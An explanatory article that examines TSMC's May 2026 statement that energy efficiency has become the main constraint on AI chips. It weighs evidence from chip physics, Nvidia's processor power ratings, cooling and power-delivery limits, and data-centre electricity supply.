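# TSMC's claim that energy efficiency now limits AI chip design

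## What TSMC said in May 2026 and what it means

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the AI processors that Nvidia and AMD design, along with custom AI chips for Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. On 28 May 2026 Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, told reporters in Amsterdam that TSMC's customers want better energy efficiency more than any other improvement. Reuters went further, reporting that energy efficiency, rather than computing power, had become the main constraint on future chips.

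If electricity and heat limit AI computing, as the broader version of the claim holds, more efficient chips or new power stations would allow more of it. But if factories can't make chips fast enough, more efficient chips would mostly lower electricity bills.

### The briefing

Zhang spoke at a press briefing during TSMC's Technology Symposium, a yearly event for customers. Few direct quotes from him have been published. Sterling, the Reuters reporter, quoted him as saying that "the area customers most want improvement in is energy efficiency", and that this applied to everyone from makers of phones and small connected devices to builders of AI data centres. Sterling's opening sentence attributed a stronger view to him without quoting him directly, saying that AI's demand for electricity is making energy efficiency "rather than computing power the main constraint" on chip development. A day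 later, TrendForce's *TSMC Says Energy Efficiency Is Emerging as a Higher Priority* (2026) changed this to "the defining constraint", based on the Reuters report.

Zhang may well have said something like this in person, but no published quotation from him contains the claim that energy efficiency now limits AI chip design. The wording is also slightly inaccurate, because power and heat set the limits, and efficiency determines how much computing fits within them.

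TSMC has come closer to the Reuters wording elsewhere. *A Shared Commitment to Energy-Efficient AI*, an article on the company's website, describes the growth of AI computing as "increasingly constrained" by the difficulty of delivering power and removing heat, and refers to a "power wall". Reuters's paraphrase therefore does not misrepresent the company, but the claim still needs evidence, and a remark about what customers want does not provide it.

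BeBeez's *Energy efficient compute is most important attribute for customers, TSMC claims* (2026) carries a second account of the briefing, from the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. It agrees with the Reuters quotation and adds that TSMC aims to improve efficiency by 30 per cent with each generation of its technology, a target Zhang said it was on course to meet. He also saw "a clear solution path" for handling the heat from chips that draw 1,000 watts, though he would not describe the new materials he expected to help. His confidence seems at odds with the idea that heat is now the main limit on chips, but a supplier has an incentive to sound confident.

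According to the Reuters report, which CNA published in full, Zhang also said that packing transistors more densely remains central to TSMC's plans, while joining chips closely together and sending signals as light are growing in importance. TSMC had said in April that it would put off buying the next generation of lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto silicon. Price is a simpler explanation for the delay than the one Reuters gave, which was that efficiency had become more urgent than smaller circuitry. An earlier Reuters report, reproduced by SemiWiki, put the new machines at $400 million each, roughly double the price of the older ones, and quoted Zhang praising TSMC's researchers for getting more out of the equipment the company already has.

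### Who designs the chips

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. It said in its 2024 annual report that it never competes with its customers because it sells no chips under its own name. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, according to its *Company Profile*.

The foundry offers these customers a choice of processes. A process, or node, is one generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as N3, N2 or A14. The names once referred to the size of a part of the transistor, the tiny switch that chips are built from, but they no longer correspond to any physical size. A newer process generally gives smaller transistors that switch faster or use less energy. TSMC expects A14, due in 2028, to need up to 30 per cent less power than N2 at the same speed.

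TSMC's customers design the chips. Nvidia's engineers, for example, decide what circuits their chip contains, how much memory sits beside it, how fast it runs and how much power it may draw. Both companies are responsible for efficiency, because the foundry largely determines how much energy a transistor uses each time it switches, and the designer determines how many switches a given task needs.

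This also affects how to read "customers" in Zhang's remark. Nvidia and AMD mostly do not pay the electricity bills of the data centres that use their chips; they hear about those bills from their own buyers. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft both commission chips and run them, so their wishes are better evidence of what data centre operators need.

### Power, energy and the binding constraint

Energy is measured in joules, and power is the rate at which something uses energy: one watt is one joule per second. A chip's performance is the useful work it does per second. For a chip running a language model, a convenient unit of work is the token, a short word or part of one that the model reads or produces. Dividing performance by power gives performance per watt. Because the seconds cancel, this is the same quantity as work per joule. Turned round, the definition becomes

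performance = power × performance per watt.

The equation shows that a designer who wants more performance can raise the power, the performance per watt, or both. It is true of every chip, so it doesn't by itself show which quantity is scarce. In practice, designers have been raising the power. According to TSMC's figures, the power drawn by one package of AI chips tripled in five years.

Suppose an AI chip draws 1,000 watts and produces 10,000 tokens per second, or 10 tokens per joule. A new version that produces tokens at the same rate on 700 watts gets about 14.3 tokens per joule. It uses 30 per cent less power and does 43 per cent more work per joule. Both figures describe the same gain, and journalists who report "30 per cent better efficiency" seldom make clear which measure they mean. TSMC usually advertises the cut in power at equal speed.

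A data centre whose processors may draw at most one megawatt (its power budget) can run 1,000 of the old chips and produce 10 million tokens per second. It can run 1,428 of the new chips and produce about 14.3 million on the same electricity. But if the supplier can deliver only 800 chips, either kind produces 8 million tokens per second, and the new ones only save money, by drawing 560 kilowatts instead of 800.

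Economists call a limit the binding constraint if loosening it alone would raise output, while loosening the others would not. For the owner with plenty of chips, the binding constraint is electricity, and extra chips would sit idle. For the owner with 800 chips, it is chip supply, and a bigger grid connection would go unused. Two companies can face different binding constraints at the same time, and relieving one constraint can make another bind. For the second owner, electricity would start to bind at 1,000 of the old chips or 1,428 of the new ones.

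### Three claims in one

Reports of the Amsterdam briefing combine three claims that need separate evidence. In the published quotation, Zhang made only the customer claim, that chip buyers now rank energy efficiency above every other improvement. The design claim is that power and heat, rather than the number of available transistors, limit what a chip can do. The deployment claim is that electricity supply, both at the data centre and from the grid, limits how much AI computing anyone can use.

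Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. Only the customer claim would hold if electricity were plentiful but expensive, chips ran well within their cooling limits, and buyers put efficiency first to save money. Only the design claim would hold if a processor already produced all the heat its cooling could remove, but the data centre had electricity to spare and buyers cared most about price. Only the deployment claim would hold if finished buildings waited years for a grid connection, but each chip could safely run faster and TSMC's customers, many of whom make parts for phones and cars, asked first for cheaper chips.

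The claims partly support one another. A shortage of electricity gives operators a reason to want efficient chips, so demand for those chips is weak evidence of a shortage. It is weak because high electricity prices, hot phones or short battery life would also create that demand.

### How far to trust Zhang on the customer claim

Zhang is unusually well placed to know what chip designers ask for. He runs business development and global sales, and is responsible for the technology roadmap and customer relationships, according to TSMC's *Executives* page. Requests from Nvidia, AMD and Google for the next process reach his organisation. He also has a doctorate in electrical engineering and spent many years working on circuit technology at Intel.

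But Zhang is the head of sales, and he was speaking at a sales event, one of the symposiums that TSMC (2026) describes as its largest annual customer events. Fortune (2024) had already pointed out that the company's near-monopoly on the most energy-efficient chip technology left it well placed to profit from an energy squeeze. In an earlier interview with Tom's Hardware, *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, Zhang put the gain from each new generation at about 30 per cent in power efficiency, 20 per cent in transistor density and 15 per cent in performance. By these figures, TSMC's chip technology improves most in power efficiency, which is also the improvement he says customers want most. This may be because TSMC listened to them and aimed its research accordingly.

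Zhang has also been saying this for years. In *Semiconductor Industry*, a talk to circuit designers, Zhang (2024) said that the aim of shrinking transistors "really comes down to" energy-efficient computing. In *TSMC Technology Interview* (Cutress, 2025), a conversation from an earlier European symposium, he called energy-efficient computing "the king" for AI. He is therefore unlikely to have invented the point for the Amsterdam press, and the briefing is poor evidence of a change in 2026, although Reuters presented it that way.

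In the Tom's Hardware interview, Zhang was asked why customers were bringing more designs to N2 in its first two years than they had to the two previous generations. He said electricity was the biggest single cost of a data centre, so a more advanced process pays for itself. The demand for N2 is consistent with that explanation, but N2 is also denser and faster, so the number of designs can't show whether efficiency, density or speed attracted customers.

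The point about cost is doubtful for AI data centres. A 1,000-watt processor running continuously for a year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which costs $876 at ten cents each. Even if cooling and other equipment double that, the total over five years is under $9,000, while a leading AI processor sells for tens of thousands of dollars. If operators of AI data centres do rank efficiency first, a limit on how much electricity they can get would explain it better than the cost of that electricity.

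### What customers themselves have said and done

Buyers have made few public statements, and those few mention efficiency alongside other things. In a 2023 interview relayed by TechPowerUp, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that both performance and energy efficiency need to keep improving, and she put neither ahead of the other. TSMC itself buys servers for its offices and factories. In a case study published by AMD, a director in TSMC's IT department said that it chooses suppliers on "pricing, performance, and power efficiency". Both statements are compatible with the customer claim, but neither supports its ranking, and the case study is marketing material.

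TSMC's other executives have been less definite than Zhang. Two weeks before Amsterdam, at the company's symposium in Hsinchu, they listed power efficiency as one of several demands, alongside computing density, fast connections and control of heat, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC symposium spotlights AI expansion, advanced packaging demand* (2026). Customers want more computing in total as well as more computing per joule. *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview* (Nenni, 2026) reports a TSMC projection that the number of computing transistors in a single package will grow by up to 48 times between 2024 and 2029. Customers also want more chips. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges, targets record five-fab ramp* (2026) describes TSMC doubling the pace at which it adds advanced manufacturing capacity.

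The phrase "across the board" needs the most care when applied to phones. Phones have small batteries and no fans, so their makers have good reason to care about efficiency. Techzine's *TSMC considers trade war effects “noise” as it projects 10% growth*, a report on the previous year's Amsterdam symposium, noted that makers of the most expensive phones were using new processes to save energy more than to open apps faster. These reasons are unrelated to AI's demand for electricity, which Reuters gave as the cause of the change.

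Phone makers will also pay less for efficiency than data centres will, and they treat it as one consideration among several. TSMC has developed a way to supply power through the back of the silicon wafer, which frees the front for signal wires and wastes less power on the way to the transistors, but makes chips more expensive to manufacture. Zhang told Cutress that the benefits outweigh this cost for AI chips. He told Tom's Hardware that phone customers would rather keep the ordinary arrangement, which balances power, performance and cost well enough for them. TSMC therefore plans to release A14 without the feature first and a version with it a year later.

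Cars fit the claim less well, because carmakers want efficiency but put reliability first. In his 2024 talk, Zhang described a friend at a carmaker whose colleagues resented him because his powerful chips used up the driving range they had worked to save. Zhang recommended a newer process, but he explained that carmakers stay a couple of generations behind because they need parts with almost no defects, and reaching that level takes years of production.

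The claim about customers is thus believable for AI data centres but less accurate for everyone else, and the only evidence for a strict ranking is Zhang's word. There are four main views on the separate question of whether power is what limits AI chips. The first is that heat and the difficulty of delivering power already stop designers from making full use of the transistors they can fit into a package. The second is that a data centre that cannot get more electricity from the grid can grow only by doing more work with each joule. The third is that factory capacity is the tighter limit, a view supported by statements about a chip shortage from C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive. The fourth is that moving data takes more energy than computing with it, so shorter connections matter more than better transistors. This is close to the thinking behind Huawei's plan for faster data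 movement, which was announced that same week and which Zhang dismissed in Amsterdam as an old idea.

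## The case that heat and power delivery limit the chip

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. The strongest version of TSMC's claim about design is that heat and power delivery now limit chips so much that extra transistors help only if each one uses less energy. The argument rests on a change in how transistors shrink that dates from about 2005.

### Where the power goes

A wire inside a chip, together with the transistors connected to it, stores a little electric charge. To change a 0 into a 1, a circuit charges the wire from the power supply, and to change it back the circuit drains the charge away. The energy ends up as heat. For a whole chip, the power that goes into switching is

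P = αCV²f

C is the capacitance, the amount of charge that the wires and transistors hold per volt. Longer wires and larger transistors have more of it. V is the supply voltage, which is squared because a higher voltage both adds more charge and gives each unit of charge more energy. The clock frequency, f, is the number of cycles per second. The activity factor, α, is the share of the capacitance that the chip charges in an average cycle. It is well below one because most circuits don't switch in any given cycle.

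Lowering the voltage by 10 per cent cuts switching power by 19 per cent. But it also makes transistors switch more slowly, so a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, power grows with the cube of the frequency, and a clock that is 10 per cent faster needs 33 per cent more power. Power has also risen faster than speed in real designs. Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its older i486 would have been in the same manufacturing technology, but drew 23 times the power, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

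Leakage, the current that flows through transistors that should be off, adds to the chip's total power use, even when the chip is idle. Leakage power equals the supply voltage times the leakage current.

### How shrinking used to keep chips cool

For decades engineers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) proposed dividing a transistor's voltage and all its lengths by the same factor, k.

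The capacitance of each circuit then falls to 1/k of its old value, and V² falls to 1/k². The smaller transistors switch k times faster, so the clock can run k times faster. Each transistor therefore uses 1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k² of the power it used before. But k² times as many transistors fit in each square centimetre, so the heat per square centimetre stays the same.

A typical chip generation shrank transistor dimensions by a factor k of about 1.4, which doubled the number of transistors and made them 40 per cent faster for the same heat. Dennard and colleagues tested this scaling rule by building transistors with k equal to 5, and the measured currents closely matched the prediction.

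The rule, now known as Dennard scaling, fails if the voltage stays put:

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, same clock | Voltage fixed, clock k times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | k | 1 | k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1/k | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² | k² |
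| Power per unit of area | 1 | k | k² |

If transistor dimensions shrink by a factor of k = 1.4 and voltage stays fixed, the new generation of chips gives off 40 per cent more heat per square centimetre than the last at the same clock speed. If clock speed also rises by a factor of k, it gives off about twice as much as the last.

Manufacturers never followed the scaling recipe exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and designers raised clock speeds faster than the transistors alone allowed. Chips therefore grew hotter even in the years when scaling worked well. By the early 1990s, microprocessors gave off more heat per square centimetre than the coil of a kitchen hot plate, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018).

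### Why the voltage stopped falling

An energy barrier holds back current in a transistor that is off, and the threshold voltage measures the barrier's height. Heat gives electrons a range of energies, so a few always get over the barrier and leak through. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies this leakage by about ten.

At room temperature, switching a transistor off takes at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold drop in current. Temperature sets this minimum, so better manufacturing can't lower it. Real transistors need more because their gates control the barrier to current imperfectly, and the National Research Council put the figure at about 100 millivolts. Newer shapes, such as the nanosheet transistors in TSMC's N2, can get closer to 60 but not below it.

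Dennard and colleagues noted this exception, writing that leakage behaviour "does not scale as desired" and that only colder chips would change it. Leakage was negligible at the time because thresholds were so high, historically around 800 millivolts. Each generation then lowered these thresholds, and by the 90-nanometre generation, in the early 2000s, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power consumption.

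Lowering a chip's supply voltage without lowering its transistors' threshold voltage slows the transistors, because their speed depends on the gap between the two. Suppose a chip draws 1,000 watts at 0.75 volts, with 800 watts used for switching and 200 lost to leakage. If an engineer lowers both voltages by 0.15 volts to save energy without losing speed, switching power falls to 512 watts. But even if leakage current grows only tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold, it grows 32-fold here, and leakage power rises to about 5,000 watts.

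Engineers stop reducing a chip's supply voltage when lowering it further would add as much leakage power as it saved in switching power. According to the National Research Council, this happens when leakage is roughly 30 per cent of switching power. Supply voltages have therefore fallen only from a little over one volt in the mid-2000s to about three-quarters of a volt, while manufacturers have packed transistors many times more densely.

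### Dark silicon

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) recounts that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because its heat would have required awkward cooling. Chipmakers largely gave up on faster clocks and instead put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This only postponed the problem, because after two generations at a fixed voltage and clock speed, a chip of the same size has four times as many transistors, each using half the power. On an unchanged power budget, only half of them can run at once. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon.

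The best-known forecast came from Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*. They combined data on more than 150 real processors with the industry's roadmap, in which supply voltage would fall by only 38 per cent between the 45-nanometre and 8-nanometre generations. For a chip of fixed size and power, they calculated that designers would have to switch off 21 per cent of the area at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. They also predicted that ordinary parallel programs would run at most 7.9 times faster by 2024, compared with 32 times faster if performance doubled with every generation.

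The physics in that forecast has held up better than its picture of future chips. AI processors escaped much of the predicted slowdown, partly because the study assumed a fixed power budget and Nvidia did not keep to one. Neural networks also consist mostly of multiplications that can run side by side, so they are much less constrained by Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a program that must run step by step limits the gain from adding cores. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) criticised the forecast for confusing the limits of silicon with Amdahl's law.

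Designers also found good uses for silicon that is mostly idle. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) pointed to specialised circuits, which do one job using much less energy and otherwise sit idle, and to on-chip memory, most of which is idle at any moment. A modern AI processor has plenty of both. Dark silicon therefore now affects what designers choose to put on the chip, and rarely appears as a blank area that nobody can switch on.

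### Getting a thousand amperes into a chip

Low voltage saves energy inside the chip but makes power harder to deliver to it. Current is power divided by voltage, so a chip that draws 1,000 watts at 0.75 volts needs about 1,330 amperes, more than a dozen houses with 100-ampere connections could draw at once.

Current heats whatever it passes through, and the power lost equals the resistance times the square of the current. Suppose the path from the voltage converter to the transistors has a resistance of 50 micro-ohms, about that of a copper wire one centimetre long and two millimetres thick. Delivering 1,000 watts to the transistors at 0.75 volts would then lose about 89 watts as heat. The voltage would also drop by 67 millivolts along the path, so the converter would have to supply nearly 0.82 volts. Delivering the same 1,000 watts at 5 volts would take 200 amperes and lose 2 watts.

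Dennard and colleagues also foresaw that voltage loss in the supply wires would become a problem. In their scheme, the voltage lost along a wire stays constant while the supply voltage shrinks, so the loss as a share of the supply voltage grows by the scaling factor k with every generation. They suggested wider supply wires. TSMC's plan to feed power through the back of the wafer is a more elaborate solution to the same problem.

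### Processor power from the H100 to Rubin Ultra

Rated power is Nvidia's term for the most power a processor may draw in a given configuration, and server builders size cables and cooling to match. The figures for the first three processors below come from Nvidia's own comparison of its chips. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the die count excludes the memory stacks in the same package.

| Processor | Year | Compute dies | Transistors | Rated power | Power per compute die |
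|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 1 | 80 billion | 700 W | 700 W |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 2 | 208 billion | 1,200 W | 600 W |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 2 | 208 billion | 1,400 W | 700 W |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 336 billion | 2,300 W (press reports) | 1,150 W |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 (planned) | 4 | not given | 3,600 W (unconfirmed) | 900 W |

The Rubin figure is less certain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, Nvidia raised the rating from 1,800 watts to 2,300 to compete better with AMD. Hashrate Index, a data service, lists both as lower and higher power settings. The higher figure can be partly checked against Nvidia's documentation, which rates a full rack of 72 Rubin processors at 227 kilowatts on the highest setting. At 2,300 watts each, the processors would use about 166 kilowatts, leaving a plausible 61 for the other chips,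 the networking and the losses.

The Rubin Ultra figure is even less reliable. It comes from a table in 3DTested's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* that still lists Rubin at its old 1,800 watts, so the true figure for Rubin Ultra may well be higher.

The table is some of the best evidence for the design claim. Under Dennard scaling, power per transistor would have halved with every generation. Blackwell Ultra draws 6.7 watts per billion transistors, and Rubin, made on a newer process, draws 6.8, or 5.4 even on its lower setting. Nvidia has used the new process to do more work per watt, but power has still risen almost in proportion to the number of transistors.

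Dividing a chip's power by the area of its silicon gives the heat per square centimetre. heise online's *Kyber Rack* gives 800 square millimetres for each of Rubin Ultra's compute dies. If the other chips' dies are the same size, Blackwell Ultra's two dies cover 16 square centimetres, and if all 1,400 watts came from them, each square centimetre would give off about 88 watts. The same calculation gives 144 watts for Rubin. An 18-centimetre cooker ring rated at 1,500 watts gives off about 6 watts per square centimetre. The chip figures are slight overestimates because the memory stacks use some of the power, but they are averages, and the busiest circuits run hotter.

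The power drawn by racks, the cabinets that hold the processors, is rising too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* puts a Blackwell rack at up to 120 kilowatts and the planned Rubin Ultra rack at up to 600 kilowatts. BeBeez's account of the Amsterdam briefing mentions chips of more than a megawatt before the end of the decade, but it almost certainly means racks.

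Phones reach a similar limit at a few watts, because they have to stay cool enough to hold. A case measuring 15 by 7 centimetres has about 210 square centimetres of surface, front and back, and still air carries off roughly one milliwatt per square centimetre for each degree the case is warmer than the room. If the case is allowed to get 18 degrees warmer than the room, the phone can shed about 4 watts. Cooling the chip better hardly helps, because the heat still has to leave through the case. The claim that energy efficiency limits chip design is therefore stronger for phones than for data centres, where an owner can buy a bigger cooling system.

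### Whether the limit moves

The main objection to the design claim is that Nvidia more than tripled its chips' power draw in four years, which it could hardly have done if power capped what a chip can do. Past forecasts of a ceiling strengthen this objection. In 2011 the National Research Council called 130 watts "the physical limit for air cooling", but server makers now cool 700-watt H100s with fans.

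Chip power has risen partly because dies got bigger. Intel's earlier 130-watt desktop processors measured about 2.6 square centimetres, so they gave off about 50 watts per square centimetre. The H100 gives off roughly 88 if its die measures 8 square centimetres. Heat per square centimetre did not rise between the H100 and Blackwell Ultra, because Nvidia doubled the power by doubling the silicon area, which also doubled the number of paths for current to enter. Rubin then raises heat per square centimetre by about 64 per cent.

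#### Liquid cooling

Liquid cooling made that jump practical. Water flows through a metal plate pressed against the processor. A litre of water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature, so the equipment can be far more compact. Nvidia's fan-cooled server with eight Blackwell Ultra processors draws about 14 kilowatts and fills ten slots of a rack. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi, describes a liquid-cooled machine with eight Rubin processors that draws about 24 kilowatts and fills two slots, which is more than eight times as much power per slot.

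Nvidia's racks have shifted to liquid cooling gradually. According to design figures in Young (2025), *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, liquid removes 80 per cent of the heat from the first Blackwell racks and 87 per cent from the Blackwell Ultra racks, and air removes the rest. Server makers are already selling cooling that matches Rubin's rating. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* offers plates and pumps sized for the full 227 kilowatts per rack.

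Nvidia also designs Rubin racks for water that enters at 45°C, which counts against the idea that heat has reached a hard limit. If the silicon has to stay below about 100°C, water at 45°C leaves a 55-degree difference to drive the heat out. Water at 25°C would leave 75 degrees, enough to remove 36 per cent more heat through the same materials. A designer who badly needed more cooling would chill the water, but Nvidia prefers it warm because chillers use electricity that could otherwise run processors.

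#### Cooling inside the package

The remaining obstacle is the stack of materials between the silicon and the water, typically a heat-conducting paste, a metal lid, more paste and the plate. Each layer adds to the temperature difference between the silicon and the water. At Rubin's 144 watts per square centimetre, a 55-degree allowance works out to 0.38 degrees for each watt per square centimetre, and doubling the heat would halve that figure.

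Engineers can remove layers between a chip and its coolant by running the liquid through channels cut into the silicon. Microsoft reported in September 2025 that, in laboratory tests, this method removed heat up to three times better than a cold plate and cut the maximum temperature rise inside a processor by 65 per cent. A threefold improvement would be enough for several more generations of chips if their heat output kept growing at the recent pace. But a laboratory test leaves out the hard parts of production, such as keeping the channels free of leaks and blockages for years and cutting them into thousands of expensive dies without ruining the dies.

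#### Higher voltage in the rack

Nvidia plans to distribute power at 800 volts of direct current in its 600-kilowatt racks. Current racks use about 54 volts, at which 600 kilowatts would need some 11,000 amperes. At 800 volts, it needs 750 amperes, and the loss in the same copper falls by a factor of more than 200. Reducing losses would save money. In Nvidia's example of a 100-megawatt site, 10 megawatts are lost in the racks. But Nvidia has only announced the plan, and there are no measured savings so far.

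The higher voltage helps only as far as the last converter. The transistors still need about 0.75 volts, and at that voltage Rubin's 2,300 watts would require nearly 3,100 amperes. Through the 50 micro-ohms of the earlier example, the loss would be about 470 watts. To keep it at the original 9 per cent of the chip's power, engineers would have to cut the resistance to 22 micro-ohms. Power delivery over the last few centimetres is therefore a harder problem than cooling, and it is where TSMC's claim about design is strongest.

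#### Whether more power means more work

Power can limit a chip even if the power budget rises every year. If it does, an existing processor should do more work when given more power. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power* reported a version of Blackwell that used about 1,000 watts and had 90 per cent of the full version's performance. By those figures, 20 per cent more power gives 11 per cent more performance, although TweakTown could not tell whether Nvidia had also disabled some of the slower version's circuits. Rubin's power reportedly rose from 1,800 to 2,300 watts along with its clock speeds, which also suggests that the earlier power budget had limited the chip.

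Tests on language models in use, rather than in training, had a different result. In 2026, Nvidia tested its software for managing the power of whole racks. The software cut the power reserved for a first-generation Blackwell rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts, and for a Rubin rack from 136 to 101, without reducing the number of tokens produced. The original power budget therefore did not limit output in these tests. Even before the cut, the power reserved for the Rubin rack was 40 per cent below its 227-kilowatt rating. Nvidia sells the software and chose the two models it tested, so other workloads may save less. Nvidia says that training, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busier, leaves less room for savings.

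A designer can also use more silicon instead of more power. Suppose a task is spread over twice as many circuits, each running at half the clock speed, and the slower clock allows the voltage to fall from 0.75 to 0.6 volts. The output is the same, but switching power drops by 36 per cent. This is realistic for AI work, which divides up easily, at least until the voltage gets too close to the transistors' threshold voltage. Strictly, power is then not the only binding constraint, because extra transistors would raise output within the same power budget. But the design needs twice the silicon for the same work, which makes it unattractive to a buyer who is already waiting for chips.

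## The case that electricity supply makes efficiency decisive

Better cooling lets Nvidia put 2,300 watts into one package, but it does not increase the data centre's electricity supply. A site's grid connection limits it to a certain number of megawatts, and enlarging that connection can take years. Until then, the owner can raise output only by raising performance per watt. The deployment claim is that much of the AI industry is now in this position. If so, a more efficient chip earns its owner more from the same connection, even where electricity is cheap.

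### Who makes the claim

"Every data center is power-constrained," Nvidia told investors on 25 February 2026, according to a transcript on VectorShift, and customers therefore choose between chip designs on performance per watt. NVIDIA's *2026 Highlights* (2026), a summary of the company's GTC conference, describes data centres as "token factories" that convert energy into tokens. According to the summary, tokens per second per watt "translate directly into revenue".

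That last step works only if somebody buys every extra token. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, seems to have no doubt that somebody will. Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune that on the February call Huang treated computing capacity and revenue as essentially the same thing. Huang repeated the point in August in NVIDIA's (2026) results announcement: "Now, compute is revenue."

Nvidia gains if its customers believe this. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company says that Vera Rubin, the system built around its Rubin processors, will deliver ten times the performance per watt of its predecessor. A customer who thinks performance per watt decides revenue will pay a great deal for the newest chip. The word "every" is also hard to reconcile with the August results, in which Nvidia's data centre revenue had more than doubled in a year. Customers probably would not have bought so many chips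 unless they expected to find electricity for them. At GTC Nvidia made a milder claim, which did not identify what is in short supply. It said that AI depends on energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and that "if one stalls, the system stalls".

Companies that have to find the electricity are more credible on this point, because they aren't using it to sell chips. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in July 2025 that power was the biggest single constraint on adding cloud capacity, though he said chips were sometimes a constraint too. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said on a podcast that autumn that he didn't have enough buildings with power to put chips in. An OpenAI manager told Ann Davis Vaughan, who covers energy for The Information, that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own. CNews' *Крупнейший в мире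 производитель чипов* (2026) reports that trouble getting electricity has slowed the expansion of Amazon's cloud business in Europe, where new data centres wait up to seven years for a connection.

These companies have an interest in publicizing a power shortage, because it puts pressure on governments to speed up permits. But investors dislike hearing that a company cannot serve its customers, so the companies' statements are still decent evidence that power was holding them back in 2025.

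### A site with 100 megawatts

Suppose a data centre has a 100-megawatt connection. Cooling, lighting and losses in converting the voltage take 20 megawatts, which leaves 80 for the racks. Inside the racks, networking, general-purpose processors and further losses take another 20. The AI processors get 60 megawatts, and at 10 tokens per joule they produce 600 million tokens per second.

The owner now installs processors with 1.4 times the performance per watt. If the rest of the rack improves as much, the processors still get 60 megawatts and output rises to 840 million tokens per second. To get the same increase from the old processors, the owner would need a 140-megawatt connection.

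But the new processors send 1.4 times as much data over the network for each joule they use, and the networking equipment may be no more efficient than before. If the other equipment in the racks needs power in proportion to the tokens it handles, it takes a larger share of the 80 megawatts and the site gains only 27 per cent:

| | Old processors | New processors, rest of rack unchanged | New processors, rest of rack equally improved |
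|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, lighting, conversion | 20 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| Other equipment in the racks | 20 MW | 25.5 MW | 20 MW |
| AI processors | 60 MW | 54.5 MW | 60 MW |
| Tokens per joule at the processor | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Tokens per second | 600 million | 764 million | 840 million |

Improving the chip therefore helps the site somewhat less than the chipmaker's figure suggests. Even without new chips, halving the 20 megawatts that go to cooling and conversion would give the racks 90 megawatts and raise output by an eighth.

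Nvidia discusses power in terms of revenue because using more efficient chips to produce more tokens can be worth far more than using them to save electricity. Suppose the owner sells tokens at ten cents per million, a price chosen only for illustration. In the table's best case, the extra 240 million tokens per second bring in about $757 million a year. If the owner instead kept output at 600 million tokens per second, the site would draw about 29 megawatts less, which saves $17.5 million a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. Even at half the price per token, the extra output is worth more than twenty times the saving.

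This argument applies only when a site already uses all the power its grid connection can supply. The longer such a site must wait for a larger connection, the more it gains from efficient chips. If a new generation of chips arrives every two years and each is 1.4 times as efficient as the last, a site that waits six years for more power can multiply its output by about 2.7 in the meantime by replacing its chips.

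### How fast demand is growing

The usual source for electricity forecasts is the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly rich countries on energy. According to its spring 2026 analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50 per cent. The IEA expected the total for all data centres to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

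By November the IEA had raised the figure slightly. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase.

Data centres cluster, so they can strain local grids even though a doubling of their electricity use, to 3 per cent of world demand, would not by itself strain power stations. They will account for around half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* (2026). In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grid can now supply at peak times, as Asianet Newsable also reports. The IEA adds that developers won't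 build all of them, so these plans exaggerate the shortage.

Electricity supply has clearly not stopped AI from growing. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, and their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The deployment claim requires that these sites would have grown even faster with more power, which cannot be determined from capacity totals.

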